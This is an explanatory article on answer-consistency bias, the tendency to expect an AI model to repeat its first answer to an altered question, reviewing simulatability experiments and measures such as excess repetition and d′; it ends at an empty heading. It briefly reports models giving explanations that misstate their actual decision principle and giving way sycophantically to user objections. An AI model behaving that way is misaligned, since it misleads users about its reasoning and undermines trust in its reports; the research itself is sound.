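# Answer-consistency bias: why people expect an AI model to repeat its first answer, and whether explanations help

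## The task: predicting a model's next answer from its last one

Answer-consistency bias is the tendency, after seeing an AI model answer a question, to overestimate how often it will give the same answer to an altered version of that question. The bias is studied in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers in this field often test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. On some versions of that test, a person can do well by mostly repeating the model's last answer, while understanding very little.

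Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and the answer of a "robot", which was in fact the language model GPT-4. The volunteers then had to guess the robot's answer to a second question. In one item, the first question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the robot answered no. The second was whether they could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard bowling pins.

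In this example, GPT-4 is the target model, the model whose answers someone is trying to predict, and the participant is the predictor. The question about the ordinary Oscars is the original question, the "no" is the original answer, and the question about the reshaped Oscars is the follow-up question. In many studies the predictor is another language model, so it matters whether each result concerns people or models.

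The item is hard to predict because a bare "no" doesn't include a reason. If GPT-4 answered no because the statuettes have the wrong shape and weight, the modification removes the obstacle and the answer should become yes. If it answered no because an Oscar is an award and not a thing to throw balls at, the answer may well stay no. In a second phase, participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-4, but it gives both reasons, along with the worry that bowling would damage the Oscars, so it still doesn't show which answer to expect. The wording of the follow-up fits one of the study's recipes, in which GPT-4 flips the original answer, works out what would make the flipped answer true, and writes that condition into the question. That makes "yes" the intended correct answer, but the predictor has to judge whether the target model will also switch to yes.

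### Simulatability and its two tests

Simulatability is how accurately a model's outputs can be predicted. The standard tests of it go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that their colleagues judged interpretability largely on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed experiments instead, including two simulation tasks that ordinary people could do.

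In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to produce a different, desired output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for "related variants", and later work has mostly used these.

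Hase and Bansal (2020) introduced the variant in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, where they ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates. Asking people to invent edits is slow, so the researchers made the edits themselves and asked participants what the model would output on the edited version. One of their target models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. It labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when the edited review called the film teary and "vibrant with devoid events". In another item, "Pretty much sucks" became "Mostly just bothers", the review still mentioned a funny moment or two, and the label stayed positive. Someone who always expects the same label gets the second item right and the first one wrong.

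This change of task made answer-consistency bias possible. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person must find a way to get a different output, so repeating the old one can't be an answer. In the later version of counterfactual simulation, the person sees the target model's original answer and then predicts its answer to a follow-up question, so they can simply repeat the original.

The temptation to predict that a model will repeat its first answer depends on the follow-up question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease, that differed in at most two features. Both questions have the same two possible answers, so a predictor can always choose the first answer again. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used a different question about the same Wikipedia passage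 as the follow-up. Its answer is either a phrase from the passage or a statement that the passage has no answer, so the original answer often won't fit. The predictors in both studies were language models. The bias is mainly a concern when both questions share a short list of possible answers, as yes/no questions do.

The main reason to treat prediction as a sign of understanding is that the alternatives are worse. One alternative is to compare an explanation with the real cause of the model's behaviour, but, as Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?*, nobody usually knows the real cause. Another is to ask people how good an explanation is. Hase and Bansal did this on a seven-point scale and found no evidence that people who rated an explanation higher then predicted the model better. A prediction, by contrast, can be shown to be wrong by comparing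 it with the model's actual answer.

An example from Karvonen and colleagues shows how an explanation can be tested this way. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two parameters were named max and min. It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. Perhaps the parameter names misled it, in which case neutral names should remove the error. When a software agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. A predictor might have expected the same answer because the code does the same thing under either pair of names, but one who understood the explanation would have foreseen the change.

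The test has limits. For Karvonen and colleagues, an explanation is a claim about behaviour that an experiment can check, not a claim about the model's internal computation. They concede that the predictions have no use in themselves, since anyone with access to the model can ask it the altered question. A predictor can also fail for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In an example that Mayne and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a model has reasoned that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which its reasoning about the hummingbird doesn't reveal.

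### Explanations that the model writes itself

Hase and Bansal's explanations came from algorithms separate from the target model, but the explanations that matter most for chatbots are self-explanations, which the target model writes in ordinary language. These come in two kinds: chain-of-thought explanations, which are step-by-step reasoning the model writes before its answer, and post-hoc explanations, which are justifications it writes afterward. The text about the Oscars is a chain-of-thought explanation, since it has the heading "Trace of reasoning" and ends with the answer.

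A language model generates each word from the words before it, so written reasoning can influence the answer only if it comes first. A justification written afterward can still correctly describe what the answer was based on.

Neither kind of explanation is guaranteed to report what produced the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, how convincing it seems to a human reader, from its faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. They think self-explanations are highly plausible but doubt that they are faithful, for three reasons. First, the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no extra access to how that process works. Second, asking for an explanation can change the decision. Third, language models tend to agree with their users and sometimes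 make things up, so a coherent rationale may have little to do with the real cause.

Their paper is an opinion piece, and its point about access is open to dispute. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped other language models predict it better than explanations written by outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model has no special information about itself.

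The same study includes an example of a misleading explanation. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue straight, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. All five language models used as predictors failed to predict this. Anyone who applied the stated principle would have predicted the same choice both times, so a predictor who repeats the original answer has not necessarily ignored the explanation.

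### Three ways to guess without modelling the target

Modeling the target means asking what led this particular model to answer "no" and whether the edit affects that. People can also guess the next answer in ways that take less effort.

A predictor could repeat the original answer, ignore the robot and answer the question themselves, or assume that any edit changes the answer, perhaps because they think nobody would ask again otherwise. For the reshaped Oscars, someone who repeats the original answer predicts no. Someone who answers for themselves probably predicts yes, since an object that meets the specifications of a bowling pin will work as one. Someone who thinks every edit matters also predicts yes, as does a careful predictor who has concluded that GPT-4 answered no because of the Oscars' shape and weight. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a single correct guess about how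 the predictor made it.

The errors are more informative, if there are enough of them. A missed change means predicting the same answer when the model changed it, and a false change means predicting a change that didn't happen. On yes/no questions, someone who always expects the model to repeat its answer makes only missed changes, and someone who always expects a change makes only false changes. Someone who predicts from their own view of the truth can make both, depending on where the model's answers differ from that view.

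Neither always expecting a repeated answer nor always expecting a new one suits the way language models behave. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which changes to spacing, capitalisation or punctuation altered a model's output, so a follow-up question that looks equivalent to a human reader can still get a new answer. But many edits that look important have little or no effect. The test items of Karvonen and colleagues include edits that their investigating agent selected as promising but that changed the rate of the behaviour under study by 15 percentage points or less.

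Hong and Roth tried to block one of these shortcuts in the bowling-pin study by telling participants, under a heading marked "Very important", to guess the robot's answer and not to give their own opinion. They came close to suggesting the other two when they listed "same conditions → same answer" and "opposite conditions → opposite answer" among the "typical patterns" in the guidelines for the phase without explanations. These rules are reasonable, and applying them requires reading the follow-up question properly, but a participant who repeated the original answer may just have been following the advice. Participants also had no "I don't know" option. Those who had no idea were to choose the lowest confidence rating, pick yes or no anyway, and write that they were guessing, so some of the repeated answers may reflect guessing more than beliefs about GPT-4.

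### How this differs from relying too much on AI advice

Answer-consistency bias is easy to confuse with over-reliance, a better-known problem in which a person adopts an AI system's answer when they should have rejected it, partly because researchers call both "anchoring". Hong and Roth use the term for language-model predictors that reuse the target model's answer to an earlier question. In research on AI advice, the anchor is usually the system's answer to the same question the person is trying to answer.

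In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment of that second sort. They showed 47 online workers a student's record and an AI prediction, and asked them to judge whether the student would pass or fail a class. They measured anchoring by how often the workers agreed with the AI. In some trials, the researchers replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. Workers disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case, and 67% when they had 25.

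The right answer in that experiment is a fact about the student, whereas in counterfactual simulation it is whatever the target model outputs, even if the output is wrong. So a person can rely too much on a model's answer without expecting the model to repeat it, or expect a repeat without relying on the answer. Someone who thinks the robot was wrong, and that Oscars would work as bowling pins, has not relied on it but may still predict a second "no". Someone else may accept the first "no" as true and predict "yes" for the reshaped Oscars. For the same reason, the finding that extra time helps people reject bad advice does not carry over to predicting a model. Extra time lets people consult their own knowledge of students, but in the prediction task they have to work out what the model will say about bowling, not what is true.

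*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) examines a different anchor, the user's first impression of the whole system. The researchers analysed data from 110 students who had used a video-search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Students who saw the tool's strengths first got more of the rules wrong than students who saw its weaknesses first, which the researchers attributed to over-reliance.

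The students then did a separate task, in which each of them predicted, for 12 video frames, whether the tool would match the frame to a given search. This was closer to forward simulation, because they were shown no original answer that they could repeat. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Neither the order in which they had seen the tool's strengths and weaknesses nor the presence of explanations significantly affected their accuracy, though the explanations made them more confident.

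## How to measure the bias, and when repeating is reasonable

The obvious way to look for answer-consistency bias is to count how often a predictor repeats the original answer. Hong and Roth do this with an indicator, which equals 1 if the predicted answer to a follow-up question matches the original answer and 0 otherwise. Its average over all follow-up questions is the repetition rate, so a predictor who repeats the original answer on 140 of 200 questions has a repetition rate of 0.70. Hong and Roth applied the measure to language models acting as predictors, but it works the same way for people.

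They call this average a bias towards the original answer, but a high repetition rate doesn't show a bias on its own. If the target model repeats its answer 90% of the time, a predictor who gets every answer right will also have a repetition rate of 90%. If the model repeats its answer only half the time, a predictor with a 90% rate has missed most of the changes.

### Excess repetition

The remedy is to subtract the target model's own rate of repetition. Let p be the flip rate, H the share of the model's real changes that the predictor foresees, and F the false-change rate, which is the share of unchanged answers where the predictor wrongly expects a change. The predictor repeats the original answer in two situations. One is a missed change, which happens on p(1 − H) of all follow-up questions. The other is a correct prediction of no change, which happens on (1 − p)(1 − F). The model itself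 repeats its answer on 1 − p of them, so:

excess repetition = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F) − (1 − p) = p(1 − H) − (1 − p)F

Excess repetition is therefore the share of missed changes minus the share of false changes. Accuracy is 1 minus their sum. A predictor can have zero excess repetition by making no errors, or by making both kinds equally often. For example, if the model changes half its answers on a test, someone who tosses a coin for every prediction has zero excess repetition without understanding the model.

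The result also depends on how often the questions lead the model to change its answer. Suppose a predictor foresees 40% of real changes and has a false-change rate of 20%. Excess repetition is 0.20 if the model changes half its answers, zero if it changes a quarter, and −0.12 if it changes a tenth. The same predictor can therefore appear to have answer-consistency bias, no bias, or the opposite bias.

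Hong and Roth avoid part of this problem by comparing each predictor's repetition rate with and without explanations. The target model's answers are the same in both phases, so its own repetition rate cancels out, as long as the predictor is tested on the same questions both times. A fall in the predictor's repetition rate, which they mostly found among model predictors, is then also a fall in excess repetition. But the predictor could have gone from repeating too much to repeating the right amount, or from the right amount to too little.

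### Spotting changes and leaning towards "same"

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, uses H and F differently. It separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they give one of the two responses. The first quantity is sensitivity, written d′, and the second is the criterion, written c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.2) is −0.84, because a fifth of the curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations below its middle.

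The theory assumes that each follow-up question gives the predictor an impression of how likely a change is. These impressions tend to be stronger when the model does change its answer, but the impressions for changed and unchanged answers form overlapping bell curves. The predictor says "change" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the curves is d′, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them. A d′ of zero means the predictor can't tell changed answers from unchanged ones. A positive c means the predictor leans towards "same", and a negative c means a lean towards "change".

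Suppose a model answers 200 follow-up questions and changes its answer on 100 of them, so p = 0.5. Without explanations, a predictor correctly predicts 40 of the 100 changes and wrongly predicts 20 others. With explanations, the predictor correctly predicts 60 changes in both case A and case B, but wrongly predicts 37 others in case A and still 20 in case B.

| | H | F | Repetition rate | Excess repetition | Accuracy | d′ | c |
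|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Case A | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.515 | 0.015 | 0.615 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Case B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

The explanation in case A brings the repetition rate almost exactly to the model's 0.50 but leaves d′ unchanged. The predictor now expects changes more often everywhere, even where there are none, and gets only three more questions right out of 200. In case B the predictor still repeats too often, but it has learned something about which edits matter and gets 20 more right. Judging by repetition alone would therefore favor the explanation in case A, even though the one in case B improves accuracy more.

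Removing the bias improves accuracy surprisingly little in this example. With d′ at 0.59 and half of the answers changing, no threshold gives an accuracy above about 62%. Any further gain would require people to get better at telling changed answers from unchanged ones.

An anchor can affect both sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). In *Perceptual anchoring effects*, Garcia‐Marques and Fernandes (2023) asked people whether a visual display contained a feature in a higher or lower proportion than a "randomly selected value", then asked them to estimate the proportion. Across 49 combinations of values and displays, they found evidence of a response bias and a change in sensitivity. Their participants weren't predicting what an AI model would do, but the result is a reason to report d′ and c together.

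Someone who always repeats the original answer has H = F = 0, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts slightly before calculating either number. The bell curves are also an assumption. With only a few dozen questions, the estimates are rough.

### How consistent current models are

How much repetition is too much to predict depends on how often the target model repeats itself, which varies greatly with the model and the kind of follow-up question.

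The mildest follow-up is the same question reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off. They scored each answer as right or wrong, with "no attempt" as a third option for factual questions. GPT-4.1's score on the original wording differed from its most common score across the wordings for 3% of school maths problems and 14% of short factual questions. The highest figure for any model was 23%. These models are now old, and the measure misses a switch from one wrong answer to another.

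The best evidence for current models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers tested 18 models on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in 136 families of four, and those within a family differ in details like names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The researchers ran each task six times.

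GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt. Its estimated chance of getting a whole family right, with four attempts at each of its four versions, was 92.4%. The figures were 93.4% and 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, and 68.7% and 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came last. Kelly and colleagues score whether answers are correct, and two versions of a task can have different correct answers, so these figures don't measure how often a model repeats its answer. They also kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models are probably steadier on ordinary questions.

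Models can answer questions about values more consistently than people do. In a comparison in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer across paraphrases about 85% of the time, a model called Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Someone who assumed that these models change their answers as often as people do would predict too many changes.

Models can also repeat themselves when logic requires a change. Scout gave contradictory responses to opposing personality items about 21% of the time, so a predictor who expects opposite questions to get opposite answers will sometimes be wrong about Scout. Similarly, in 8% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that made the question different. If someone has watched such a model solve the ordinary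 puzzle, the best prediction for the altered one may be the same answer, even though it is no longer correct.

Deliberate edits to a question change the answer far more often than paraphrases do. In Hong and Roth's question sets, the flip rate ranges from about 35% to 53%. Someone who has mostly asked chatbots reworded versions of the same question could therefore have a reasonable idea of their consistency and still expect too much repetition on these question sets.

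Even for a single model, the flip rate on one kind of follow-up may not carry over to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how eleven frontier models respond when a user objects to their answer, comparing each conversation with a copy that lacked the objection. Some objections asserted the opposite answer, and others only challenged the model's answer. The models that gave way most to one kind were not, in general, the ones that gave way most to the other. An objection's effect was also several times larger on questions where the model was close to the boundary between two answers. An objection is different from an altered question, but in both cases it would presumably help a predictor to consider how sure the model was to begin with.

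### Repetition after a wrong answer

Hong and Roth also measure the repetition rate on only the items where the target model got the original question wrong. They consider repetition there "clearly undesirable" and call the switch to the other answer a "flip-back". But the predictor's task is to predict the model's answer, right or wrong. Their view would make sense if the predictor had to answer the follow-up question correctly.

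One of the examples given to GPT-4 for writing follow-up questions shows the difficulty. The original question is whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan, and the correct answer is yes. The follow-up asks the same thing for a sea level 4,000 metres higher, which makes the correct answer no. If a model wrongly answers no to the original question and then gets the follow-up right, it will answer no both times. Someone who predicts the second no because it is the correct answer has predicted the model accurately, but the prediction still counts as "undesirable" repetition.

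If the follow-up is a paraphrase, its correct answer is still yes, and someone who predicts another "no" expects the model to repeat its mistake. That prediction is often reasonable. When GPT-4.1 got the original wording wrong in tests by Faghih and colleagues, its majority result across the wordings was right only 7% of the time on short factual questions and 22% on school maths problems, with the other two question sets in between. The remaining results include refusals and new wrong answers as well as repetitions, but on a yes/no question whose correct answer stays the same, a second wrong answer must repeat the first.

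Hong and Roth's intuition has some support. GPT-4.1's right answers were more stable than its wrong ones on three of the four question sets. On the school maths problems, only 2% of its right answers turned wrong. A predictor who knows the original answer was wrong therefore has some reason to expect a change more often than usual.

The results for current models on easy tasks support them more strongly. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one version of a task only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the task families with any failure had failures on only one of the four versions, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. Someone who sees such a mistake can reasonably expect the right answer next time.

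The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of questions. A model that never learned an obscure fact won't produce it when someone rephrases the question, whereas a model that miscounts the mugs in one picture usually can count mugs. Whether a mistake will recur depends on why the model made it, and the second measure doesn't account for this. A fairer measure would calculate excess repetition by comparing the predictor's repetition rate with the target model's own rate on only the wrong-answer items.

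### When repeating is the best guess

If the model changes its answer with probability p, the odds that it repeats itself are (1 − p)/p. A predictor who wants to be right as often as possible should predict a change only if the edit is strong enough evidence to outweigh those odds. For example, if the model repeats its answer 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, so the predictor should predict a change only for kinds of edits that are more than nine times as common among questions where the model changes its answer as among questions where it doesn't.

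A person can show answer-consistency bias, in the sense of systematic excess repetition, because they know little about the model and are predicting as accurately as they can. For example, the imaginary predictor without an explanation has a d′ of 0.59. If the model changes 30% of its answers, then under the assumptions of signal detection theory, this predictor's most accurate strategy is to predict the same answer on about 93% of follow-up questions, 23 percentage points more often than the model gives it. That strategy would be about 71% accurate, compared with about 67% if the predictor matched the model's repetition rate of 70%. With a d′ of 1.10, the best strategy would involve only about 11 points of excess repetition. If the model changes exactly half of its answers, and the predictor knows this, the most accurate strategy is to predict the same answer half the time.

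The easiest evidence for a predictor to use is how similar the two questions look, but it can mislead. Hong and Roth give "Do all birds fly?" and "Do some birds fly?" as an example of one of their edits. The questions differ by one word but have opposite correct answers. In their data, adding background facts to a question changed the text far more than swapping a word like "all" for "some", yet it flipped slightly fewer answers. Whether an answer changes depends on whether the edit affects the model's reason for giving it.

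Research on AI advice also addresses when it is rational to stay close to an AI's answer. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) criticises the pass-or-fail experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match. In the first experiment's main trials, the AI was right only 58% of the time, counting the predictions that were deliberately wrong. Collins argues that people who followed the AI were using a sensible prior belief, and that using information isn't necessarily a bias just because it makes a decision worse.

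Rastogi and colleagues offer a partial answer with a mathematical model that distinguishes rational use of an AI's prediction from anchoring. In the model, a rational person multiplies the odds of "pass" by a factor that reflects how informative the AI's prediction is. Anchoring bias means raising this factor to a power β greater than 1, which gives the AI too much weight. But the experiments measure how often people agree with the AI, and estimating β from that also requires knowing how accurate they believed the AI to be.

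If an AI is equally reliable for passes and fails, a "pass" from one that is 85% accurate multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. At 58% accuracy, the factor is about 1.4. If someone believes the researchers and reasons perfectly (β = 1), an observer who uses the true accuracy will estimate that person's β at more than 5. The same confusion can arise in counterfactual simulation if participants have a reasonable but mistaken idea of the flip rate.

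Collins also noticed that the conditions in the second experiment that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions made them less likely to follow right ones too, so overall performance hardly changed. This resembles case A, where the lean changes without affecting the ability to discriminate. Collins thinks the more common mistake with AI advice is to depart from it too much. The corresponding mistake in predicting a model would be too many false changes.

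Repeating an answer also saves effort. In the classic anchoring experiment, people who had seen a wheel of fortune stop at a high number gave higher estimates of the share of African countries in the United Nations than people who had seen a low one. The usual explanation is that people start from the number and adjust away from it, but stop too early. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that stopping early can be rational, because each adjustment takes time and at some point the expected gain in accuracy is no longer worth that time.

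If they are right, people should adjust less when they have more to lose by taking time, and more when they have more to lose by being wrong. In a companion paper, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) report two experiments with people that confirmed both predictions, whether the starting number came from the experimenter or from the participants themselves. Similarly, a volunteer who loses nothing by guessing wrong has little reason to spend a minute working out why GPT-4 rejected the Oscars as bowling pins. Higher stakes might not be enough to change this. In earlier experiments that Lieder and colleagues review, people who were motivated to be accurate adjusted more only when they knew which way to adjust, and someone who doesn't know the model's reason may not know which way an edit should move its answer.

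These experiments were about numerical estimates, which people can move part of the way from the anchor. A yes/no prediction can't be partly adjusted, but the confidence behind it can. *Pause before action* applies the account by Lieder and colleagues to a two-way choice. Its simulated people judge whether more than half of a grid is black by adjusting a numerical estimate step by step and then checking whether it is above or below 50%. A person predicting a model could likewise start nearly certain that it will repeat its answer, become less certain while thinking about the edit, and stop before the probability of a change reaches 50%. They would then predict that the model will repeat its answer, even though everything they had thought of pointed towards a change.

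## What experiments with people have found

Researchers have run only a few experiments in which people see a model's answer and then predict its answer to an altered question. The published results show how often people were right, but not how often they expected the same answer again. The evidence on answer-consistency bias is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from comparing people's accuracy with the score they would have got by always predicting that the model would repeat its answer.

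### A test in which always repeating scores 50%

Hase and Bansal's experiment is the best suited to detecting the bias. Their 32 undergraduates had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. Besides the film-review model, the researchers used one that used a person's record to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the counterfactual test, each participant saw up to 32 reviews or records, along with the correct label, the model's label and an edited version. A program made the edits by swapping a few words in a review for similar ones, or by changing one to three entries in a record. Participants predicted the model's label for each edited version. They then went through the same items again with an explanation of the model's original label.

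Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that each had a 50% chance of changing the label. Someone who always predicted the same label would therefore be right about half the time. Participants knew about this balance, because a screening test checked that they understood it, so predicting "same" more often than "different" would be hard to defend as a sensible guess about how often the label changes.

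Across 1,063 responses, average accuracy before the explanations was 63.13%. People did better than if they had always expected the model to repeat its answer, but they may still have expected repetition too often. The paper doesn't report missed changes and false changes separately, and when half of the labels change, people could reach 63% accuracy while predicting repetition in anywhere from 13% to 87% of cases. At 87%, they would have predicted no false changes and foreseen only about a quarter of the real ones. At 50%, they would have foreseen 63% of the real changes and wrongly expected a change in 37% of the other cases. Hase and Bansal put their data online, so anyone could count the two kinds of error if the files pair each prediction with the model's label.

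The paper does show the direction of the errors for two of the film reviews. In one, "sucks" became "bothers" and the label stayed positive, and 3 of 6 responses were right before the explanations and 5 of 6 after. In the other, the "bittersweet film" became a "teary" one and the label switched to negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were right, and the other 6 missed the change. That looks like answer-consistency bias, but two items can't establish a tendency, and Hase and Bansal picked these to illustrate a success and a failure.

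The explanations came from five methods. The table gives each method's change in accuracy between the two rounds, in percentage points, and p, the probability of a change at least that large if the method had no effect.

| Method | What participants saw | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words or entries, with weights for how strongly each pushed the label | +5.25 | .309 |
| Anchor | A short rule under which the label will very probably stay the same | +5.66 | .140 |
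| Prototype | The most similar known example, and the features that made it similar | +9.53 | .032 |
| Decision Boundary | A series of edits that ends in the opposite label | +2.48 | .667 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +7.36 | .122 |

The two reviews show why an explanation might or might not help. For the review containing "sucks", LIME gave most of the positive weight to "funny" and "moment". The edit left both words alone, so a participant could work out that the label would probably stay positive. For the other review, Anchor's rule was that the label is positive if "bittersweet" appears. The edit removed that word, so the rule no longer applied and a participant could not use it to predict the new label.

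Only Prototype produced a clear gain, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. It comes from 192 responses, equivalent to six people each finishing all 32 items, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 18 points. If none of the five methods worked, there would still be about a 15% chance of at least one reaching a p-value this low, treating the five tests as independent. But all five changes are positive, averaging about 6 points, so the explanations may have helped a little in general. Some of that gain could also come from seeing the items a second time, since no group went through them twice without explanations.

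These findings may not carry over to chatbots. The target models were small neural networks, each right a little over 80% of the time, and participants had no everyday experience with them that might lead them to expect consistency. Hase and Bansal also acknowledge that some of the edited reviews were unlike anything a real reviewer would write.

### Seven kinds of follow-up question

Hong and Roth's bowling-pin study is closer to everyday use because GPT-4 answers ordinary questions in words. The 28 volunteers were students, and 18 of them used language models frequently. The results cover 700 predictions without explanations and 700 with them, or about 25 per volunteer in each phase. The predictions were split evenly between seven kinds of follow-up question.

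For three of the kinds, a language model (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama-3.3) read the original question and answer, then wrote a follow-up whose answer it could "confidently guess". The follow-up can be a new question on the same topic, as in an example from the volunteers' guidelines, where a question about Chinese in Brazil is followed by one about Portuguese in Brazil.

The other four each change the original question in a set way. A presupposition flip adds a condition that is meant to reverse the answer, as with the reshaped Oscars. In another example, the original question is whether an uninsured person would be more likely than an insured person to decline a CT scan, and the follow-up adds that CT scans are free for everyone. Contextualisation adds background information. For example, the CT question could begin with a sentence about what a scan costs. Lexical substitution swaps a word for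 a related one, so "decline" might become "refuse". Scalar adjustment moves a word along a scale, such as from "always" to "rarely" or from "must" to "may".

The table compares the volunteers' accuracy with the scores someone would get without reading the follow-up question, by always predicting that the model will repeat its first answer or always predicting that it will change it. Both scores follow from the flip rates that Hong and Roth report.

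| Kind of follow-up | Volunteers, no explanation | Volunteers, with explanation | Always "same" | Always "change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Presupposition flip | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Contextualisation | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Lexical substitution | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
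| Scalar adjustment | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These comparisons are rough because the flip rates come from the full question sets, while the volunteers answered only a subset. In a random sample of 100 questions, the flip rate could easily be ten points higher or lower than in the full set. Hong and Roth also studied three target models but give only one flip rate for each kind of question, so GPT-4's own rates may differ.

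The volunteers did well where flips were rare and badly where they were common, as we'd expect if they mostly predicted that the model would repeat its original answer. Some also wrote that they expected the same answer because the two questions were so similar.

But repetition alone doesn't fit the numbers very well. Someone who always predicted that the model would repeat its first answer would score 0.65 on the easiest kind of question and 0.47 on the hardest, whereas the volunteers scored 0.82 and 0.36. To score 0.82 on scalar adjustments this way, they would have needed a sample in which only 18% of the answers changed, when the rate in the full set is about 40%. A random sample would almost never differ that much. Either the model's answers to the volunteers' questions were unusually stable, or people could often tell which of these edits would change the answer. I think the second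 is probably at least part of the explanation for an edit like "all" to "some", which anyone can think through.

The presupposition flips are the most puzzling result, because a score of 0.36 is worse than always predicting a repeat or always predicting a change. On questions with a flip rate of 53%, a score that low means that the volunteers expected a change more often where GPT-4 repeated its answer than where it changed it. A less strange explanation is that they saw an unusual sample of questions. If GPT-4 changed its answer on 64% of them, someone who always predicted a repeat would score exactly 0.36, and if it changed its answer on only 36%, someone who always accepted the new condition and predicted a change would get the same score. The 64% rate is closer to the 53% in the full set, so it would be less of a coincidence, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation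 is right.

On the questions written by language models, the volunteers were right 53% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from tossing a coin.

### What a gain of 14 answers can show

With explanations, people's overall accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Accuracy rose on five kinds of question, stayed the same on one and fell on one. The largest rise, for contextualisation, was six more correct predictions in a hundred. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and models, but the results for people don't support "consistently".

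If we treat the two phases as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the overall change is about −3 to +7 points. This is decent evidence against a large average benefit on these questions, but it is consistent with either a small benefit or none. If the volunteers predicted the same questions in both phases, a paired comparison would be more precise. A net gain of 14 would then be statistically significant only if fewer than about 50 predictions switched between right and wrong, and Hong and Roth don't report how many switched. Both calculations treat the predictions as independent, but the same 28 people made all of them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

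Everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, so practice could have increased the gain and fatigue could have reduced it. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did.

The instructions may also have encouraged repetition. Of the two "typical patterns" in the guidelines, one encourages repetition and the other discourages it. But the guidelines also described the explanation as the robot's reasoning "for the follow-up question", when in the bowling-pin item it was GPT-4's reasoning about the original question and ended with "So the answer is no." A volunteer who took the guidelines literally would have thought that GPT-4 had already answered the follow-up, and would have copied the "no".

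The simplest way to resolve much of this would be to calculate the volunteers' repetition rate and GPT-4's flip rate on the same questions. Hong and Roth report no repetition rate for people, but they planned to release the annotations when the paper was published. They still cited it as a preprint in a June 2026 study.

### When people can decline to guess

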